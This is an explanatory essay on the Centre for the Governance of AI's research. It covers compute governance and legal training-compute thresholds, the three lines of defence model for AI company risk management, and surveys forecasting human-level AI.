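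GovAI made the same recommendations to the official task force in its *Submission to the Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing Initial Findings*. A two-year pilot began in January 2024 (Axios, *NSF launches AI research hub*, 2024). It made open models readily available and let researchers apply for API access to certain others, according to NSF's brochure *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Microsoft pledged access to OpenAI's models. This is close to what GovAI had asked for, but other groups had made similar arguments, so it is hard to say how much credit GovAI deserves.

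Anderljung and colleagues also predicted that companies would become more reluctant to let people download their models. This has been true of the strongest American models but not of the field as a whole. The timeline of open-weight releases in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) includes Meta's LLaMA in 2023, many Chinese models, and an OpenAI model in August 2025.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

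Compute governance is the use of control over computing hardware, or information about it, to pursue AI policy goals. It is based on the fact that the chips used to train a model are physical objects, whereas anyone who has the model file can copy it almost for free. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the approach. Four of the report's 19 authors were at GovAI and five were at OpenAI.

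They gave four reasons why governments could control compute. Large training runs are hard to hide, because a cluster of 20,000 leading chips draws more than 25 megawatts of power. The owner of a chip can stop others from using it. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Governments could use their control of compute to see who is training what, steer computing power toward useful projects, or enforce rules, for example by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. They disagreed about which of these measures would be wise.

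Outsiders can also estimate how much compute went into a model. For most language models, a simple rule comes close:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. In March 2022 Google's AI company DeepMind described Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations. A thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 68 days to do this. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the length of the run could check a developer's figure for the total operations.

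### Heim and the growth of compute

GovAI's Lennart Heim helped to measure how fast training compute was rising. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected training compute figures for 123 milestone AI systems dating back to 1952. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute over time, which gives a constant doubling time for each period.

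| Period | Systems | Doubling time (range) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 21 months (17–29) | 1.5 times |
| 2010–2022, most systems | 72 | 5.7 months (4–9) | 4.3 times |
| Late 2015–2022, largest systems | 16 | 9.9 months (8–17) | 2.3 times |

A 2018 OpenAI analysis of 15 systems had put the doubling time at 3.4 months, or more than elevenfold growth a year. The new data set was much larger and showed slower growth. The figure for the largest systems is the least certain because it rests on only 16 models. The authors first picked these by intuition and then justified the choice with a statistical test, and they were not confident that the largest systems formed a separate group.

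Heim was the only one of the study's six authors to list GovAI as an affiliation, and he did part of the work on a summer fellowship at Stanford in 2021. Jaime Sevilla, the lead author, later co-founded Epoch AI. The post on the research resource was GovAI's own, and it used the study's doubling time to explain why academics were falling behind companies.

### From chip controls to legal thresholds

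On 7 October 2022 the United States banned the sale of the most important AI chips to Chinese organisations and restricted exports of the equipment for making them. GovAI had no known part in this. The ban quickly made compute governance a practical matter and showed some of its drawbacks. China retaliated by restricting exports of raw materials for chips, and Chinese companies had a stronger reason to develop their own chips. Four years later, the best open-weight model is Chinese and about three months behind the best public American one. Chinese developers have kept up despite the controls, though they might be closer still with unlimited chips.

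The controls also had a loophole, since a Chinese company that couldn't buy chips might rent them from an American cloud provider. Heim and others proposed in 2023 that providers should have to identify such customers. That October, President Biden's executive order on AI included a reporting rule along these lines for foreign customers training very large models. It also set the first prominent legal threshold based on training compute, and other lawmakers have since set their own:

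| Rule | Threshold in operations | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Notify the government, share safety test results | Ended January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Evaluate and manage systemic risk | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Starts January 2027 |

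Chinchilla's training compute was below the EU's threshold by a factor of 17 and below the American thresholds by a factor of 170. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the American thresholds now in law come from the states. In the EU, the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing such a risk.

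### What compute thresholds miss

Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but much less training text. By the same formula, it used about 5.0 × 10²³ operations, nearly as many as Chinchilla, yet it did worse on most tests. As developers find better methods, they can reach a dangerous ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold may miss models it should cover. But if rising spending doubles training compute every 5.7 months, compute grows tenfold in about 19 months, and a threshold that lawmakers set for a handful of frontier models soon covers many ordinary ones. Legislators therefore have to keep revising the threshold or replace it with direct tests of what models can do.

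The thresholds also count only the compute used to train a model, not the compute used to run it. A developer can get better answers from a smaller model by having it try a problem many times and choosing the best attempt, and since 2024 "reasoning" models have used much more compute on each answer. Two models trained with the same amount of compute may now differ greatly in ability. Controls on chips would still have some effect, because serving a model to millions of people takes large data centres.

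Stricter monitoring also carries risks. Data centre owners can find out what customers are training only by monitoring their activity, which threatens customers' privacy, and government records of every large training run would be a target for spies. Licences for large-scale computing could also shut out newcomers and entrench companies that can afford to comply, such as OpenAI. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged these dangers and recommended leaving small-scale computing out of the controls. That protects most researchers and businesses, but it also exempts small specialised models, some of which could be dangerous. Biden's order had addressed one such case by setting a threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

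## How should AI companies manage risk, and what did surveys show?

Access controls and compute thresholds leave much of the work of managing AI's risks to developers. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) used the three lines of defense model from banking to address whether a company's researchers, lawyers or governance team should be responsible for that work. Schuett also wrote about the risk-management duty in the EU's draft AI Act.

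The three lines of defence model divides up risk management so that the people who take risks are not the only ones who check them. Its origins are unclear, but Britain's financial regulator mentioned it in 2003, and it spread after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or smaller labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind did. Toby Ord, one of GovAI's advisers, had proposed a version for governments in 2021, but nobody seems to have worked out in detail how an AI company could use it.

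Schuett had already written more broadly about AI companies in a 2021 article with Peter Cihon and Seth Baum, *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*. It surveyed what nine types of actors, inside and outside a company, could do to make the company serve the public. In a summary for the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Schuett wrote that the best results often come when several of them work together. The article was probably not a GovAI paper, since GovAI's list of publications from 2021 includes other work by Schuett but not this.

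### Who sits in each line

| Line | Who at an AI company | Main job | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads and product managers, up to the chief technology or scientific officer | Build the system and manage its risks | The board, through senior management |
| Second | Risk, legal and compliance teams | Advise the first line and challenge its work | The chief executive and the board's risk committee, through the chief risk officer |
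| Third | Internal audit | Check the work of the other two | The board's audit committee |

An internal audit team is independent of management and reports to the board, so engineers checking their own model don't count as one. Most big technology companies already had such a team, but it often neglected AI's effects on society. Schuett suggested assigning some of its members to examine those effects. Smaller labs usually had no internal auditors and would have to appoint at least one.

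Schuett advised against making a company's safety, ethics and policy teams part of the second line, although they may seem like the obvious candidates. People in these teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management.

### One release decision

Suppose a company has trained a language model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and wants to release it within a month. The research lead, in the first line, lists ways people could misuse the model and tests for them. The lead decides to offer it only through the company's own service, with filters, and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable.

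The risk team, in the second line, asks how the researchers chose their tests. It finds that nobody has tried the model with other hacking tools attached, and the researchers run that test. Lawyers check which regulations apply. The chief risk officer then tells the chief executive and the board's risk committee that the risk is low.

The internal auditors investigate how far the board can trust that report. They may hire a red team, a group that tries to make the model misbehave, much as OpenAI asked outside experts to look for ways to misuse DALL·E 2 before its release. They may also find that the people who trained the model graded its safety tests and lowered the pass mark a week before the deadline. The auditors tell the board's audit committee directly what they find. Management still runs the release, but the board can press for a delay and, in an extreme case, replace the chief executive.

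The example contains the three failures that Schuett wanted to prevent. The missing test was a gap in coverage, which can arise when two teams each assume the other has dealt with a risk. The lowered pass mark made a procedure useless while it still looked sound. Without the auditors, the board would have heard only from the executives it was supposed to oversee. Outside directors work part-time, so they depend heavily on what executives tell them.

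### Does it work in other industries?

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines of defense reduce risk, even in banking. There was some evidence that internal audit by itself does. In one survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But the sample was small, and the managers' perceptions may not reflect the actual change in risk.

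Good evidence would be hard to collect. Researchers can't randomly assign companies to adopt the model, and companies that adopt it do so in different ways, which makes them hard to compare. Schuett credited GPT-3 with the second point. The model failed to prevent past scandals, which counts slightly against it, though the companies involved may have applied it badly.

Critics in finance had also described how the three lines of defense model goes wrong. Staff in the first line earn more by taking risks than by reducing them. The second line may lack the expertise to challenge those staff, or may see only what they choose to show. Extra layers of oversight cost money and can create false confidence. Davies and Zhivitskaya wrote in 2018 that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The lack of expertise may be an even greater problem in AI than in banking, because many of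 the people who understand a new model best are those who built it.

Schuett accepted most of these criticisms but thought they were reasons to set the model up well rather than to reject it. That seems fair for a lab with no independent checks, but the argument is weaker for a large company that already has auditors, where the main change would be what the auditors look at.

### From internal audit to state laws

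Schuett developed the part about auditors in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), and revised the paper later as companies began to publish safety frameworks. These frameworks set out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all committed in their frameworks to pause if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. A pause is very expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong reason to find them adequate. Schuett suggested that internal auditors should attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether a company was following its framework. They could also be a trusted contact for whistleblowers.

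OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 showed how much a board's access to information can matter. Directors who dismissed Sam Altman reportedly believed that he had withheld important information from them. Internal auditors might not have prevented the crisis, because they too can fall under management's influence and can only report what they are skilled enough to notice.

The idea has since gained some support. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, credited Schuett as one of the first to argue for it. They pointed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Companies can use internal auditors for this, but the code doesn't require them to.

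Companies mostly paid outsiders to test particular models or certify their security. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking whether companies' governance worked or whether they followed their own safety frameworks. They also noted that major models were coming out about every 110 days, so an auditor who examined each company once a year could miss three releases between visits. They suggested auditing some things more often than others, since tests of a model go out of date much faster than a review of who can stop a release.

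American states have made some voluntary practices mandatory. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. They must also let staff raise concerns anonymously and must report those concerns to directors at least quarterly, which resembles the whistleblowing role that Schuett had in mind for auditors. New York's RAISE Act will require incidents to be reported within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), described as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

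Outside auditors will conduct the Illinois audits, so these won't replace internal ones. Outsiders may lack context, companies may be reluctant to show them unreleased research, and a yearly audit shows the company at only one point in time. But an outside auditor's career doesn't depend on the company's management. There is no good evidence that GovAI influenced any of these laws. Regulators had recommended the three lines model to banks for years, and a guide from the American standards agency NIST mentioned it in connection with AI before Schuett's article appeared.

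### When did researchers expect human-level AI?

While Schuett studied how companies should handle dangerous systems, other GovAI researchers studied how soon such systems might arrive. The organisation had run surveys since it was based at Oxford. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reported a survey of 2,000 Americans about 13 problems. Respondents considered all of the problems important but had only low to moderate trust in the institutions that would have to manage them.

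In 2019 the team surveyed AI researchers. Baobao Zhang and five colleagues published the answers on ethics first, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The 524 respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected less to other military work, especially logistics. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues published the forecasts from the same survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* in June 2022.

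The team wrote to all 2,652 authors with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2018. Most replied between 16 September and 13 October 2019, and some answered a corrected version in March 2020 because an error had left out questions. The response rate was 20%. After removing people who skipped the forecasts or gave unusable answers, the team had 296 respondents, or 11% of those it contacted.

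The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The tasks came from an American database of occupations, so they included manual work. Combining the answers into one curve gave these dates:

| Chance that human-level AI exists | By |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2030 |
| 10% | 2034 |
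| 50% | 2060 |
| 90% | 2107 |

A similar survey in 2016 had produced a 50% date of 2058, so opinion had hardly changed. The team also found 49 people who had answered both surveys. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but in a group that small, the change could be due to chance.

Respondents were fairly hopeful about the consequences of human-level AI. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that it would be extremely good for humanity and a 2% chance that it would be extremely bad, for example by causing human extinction. The average for "extremely bad" was higher, at 7%, because a minority were much more worried.

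### How far to trust the answers

Such a survey can show what a group believes if those who reply resemble those who don't. Zhang and colleagues checked this using public information about non-respondents. Those who replied were more likely to be academics (80% versus 68%), more likely to be doctoral students, and less widely cited. The team saw no worrying bias, but senior researchers and those at companies, who were less likely to reply, may have had a better view of what was coming.

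The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. Some respondents estimated how likely human-level AI was in 10, 20 and 50 years, while others estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Both questions measure the same belief, but people who estimated the years gave earlier dates. The paper reports that their timelines were 57% shorter, but that figure comes from a model of the logarithm of time. In ordinary years, the wait was about 43% shorter, so 40 years would become 23. The 2016 survey had found the same effect. The 2060 forecast therefore depends partly on the wording and is only a rough indication.

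The answers were also old by the time they appeared. The fieldwork ended before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so a policymaker who read the paper in June 2022 learned what researchers had thought before large language models became widely known.

### How the forecasts have fared

Survey respondents also forecast narrower milestones, which are easier to check. They collectively gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached by the date listed below.

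| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2019 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Late 2033 | 2024 | DeepMind's Agent57, March 2020 |
| Beat top poker players | Mid-2021 | Not asked | Pluribus, July 2019 |
| Beat the best humans at *Angry Birds* | Mid-2020 | Late 2022 | Not achieved by June 2022 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2059 | 2034 | Deadline still ahead |

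At the start of 2022, the forecasters' record looked fairly good. Their 2019 answers implied that one or two milestones would be reached by then, and one had been. If anything, they had been slightly too optimistic about progress.

As language models improved, many of the forecasts turned out to be much too slow. Among those asked for a number of years, the median respondent gave AI an even chance of writing simple sorting programs in Python within 10 years, or by 2029, but ChatGPT could write them in 2022. The median forecast for matching the best students in the Putnam, a hard American mathematics competition, was 12.5 years, or about 2032. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student had scored 90.

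The median forecast for when AI would routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals was 20 years, or about 2039. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The survey's milestone also required the system to choose its own theorems, so it may not be fully met, but the hardest part was achieved more than a decade before the median forecast.

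Respondents forecast software security more accurately. They expected AI to find a serious flaw in widely used software in about six years, and Google's Big Sleep system did so in 2024, after five years. Each median comes from only 11 to 22 people, so the size of any one error means little, but the errors on mathematics and coding are large enough to matter anyway.

It is too early to tell whether the 2060 forecast is right, but more recent estimates give earlier dates. When the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, using a slightly different definition, the 50% date was 2047. Individual forecasts now vary widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave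 a median of 2040 for full automation. These are only two people's forecasts, and they predict different things, but even Erdil's date is 20 years earlier than the one GovAI published.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys are especially useful for showing how opinion changes when researchers ask the same questions twice. GovAI surveyed American local officials in the spring of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, and again a year later. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) compares the answers of 524 elected officials from the first round with those of 504 from the second.

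| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| – Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| – Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The two rounds used separate random samples, so they show a change in the group, not in particular people. A different mix of respondents could produce such a change, but the second sample had a slightly larger share of Republicans, which should have lowered support for regulation rather than raised it. ChatGPT is the most likely cause, though Hatz and colleagues could not rule out other events that year.

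Officials' support for regulation also varied by rule. Across both rounds, 80% favoured stricter data privacy and 72% wanted rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, but only 52% backed checking hiring software for bias. 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI. The results came out in January 2025, so they are a better record of how ChatGPT changed the politics of AI than of what officials think now.

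### Asking experts what companies should do

In 2023, GovAI combined its work on company risk management with its surveys. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) sent 50 statements about what leading AI labs should do to 92 experts from the labs, universities and civil society. Of the 51 who replied, about 98% agreed that labs should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous abilities, commission outside audits and use red teams.

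A response rate of 55% is good, but GovAI chose whom to invite, and people who specialise in AI safety are likely to favour safety measures. Agreeing was also easy, because an expert could endorse outside audits without saying what the auditors should be allowed to see or whether a bad result should stop a release.
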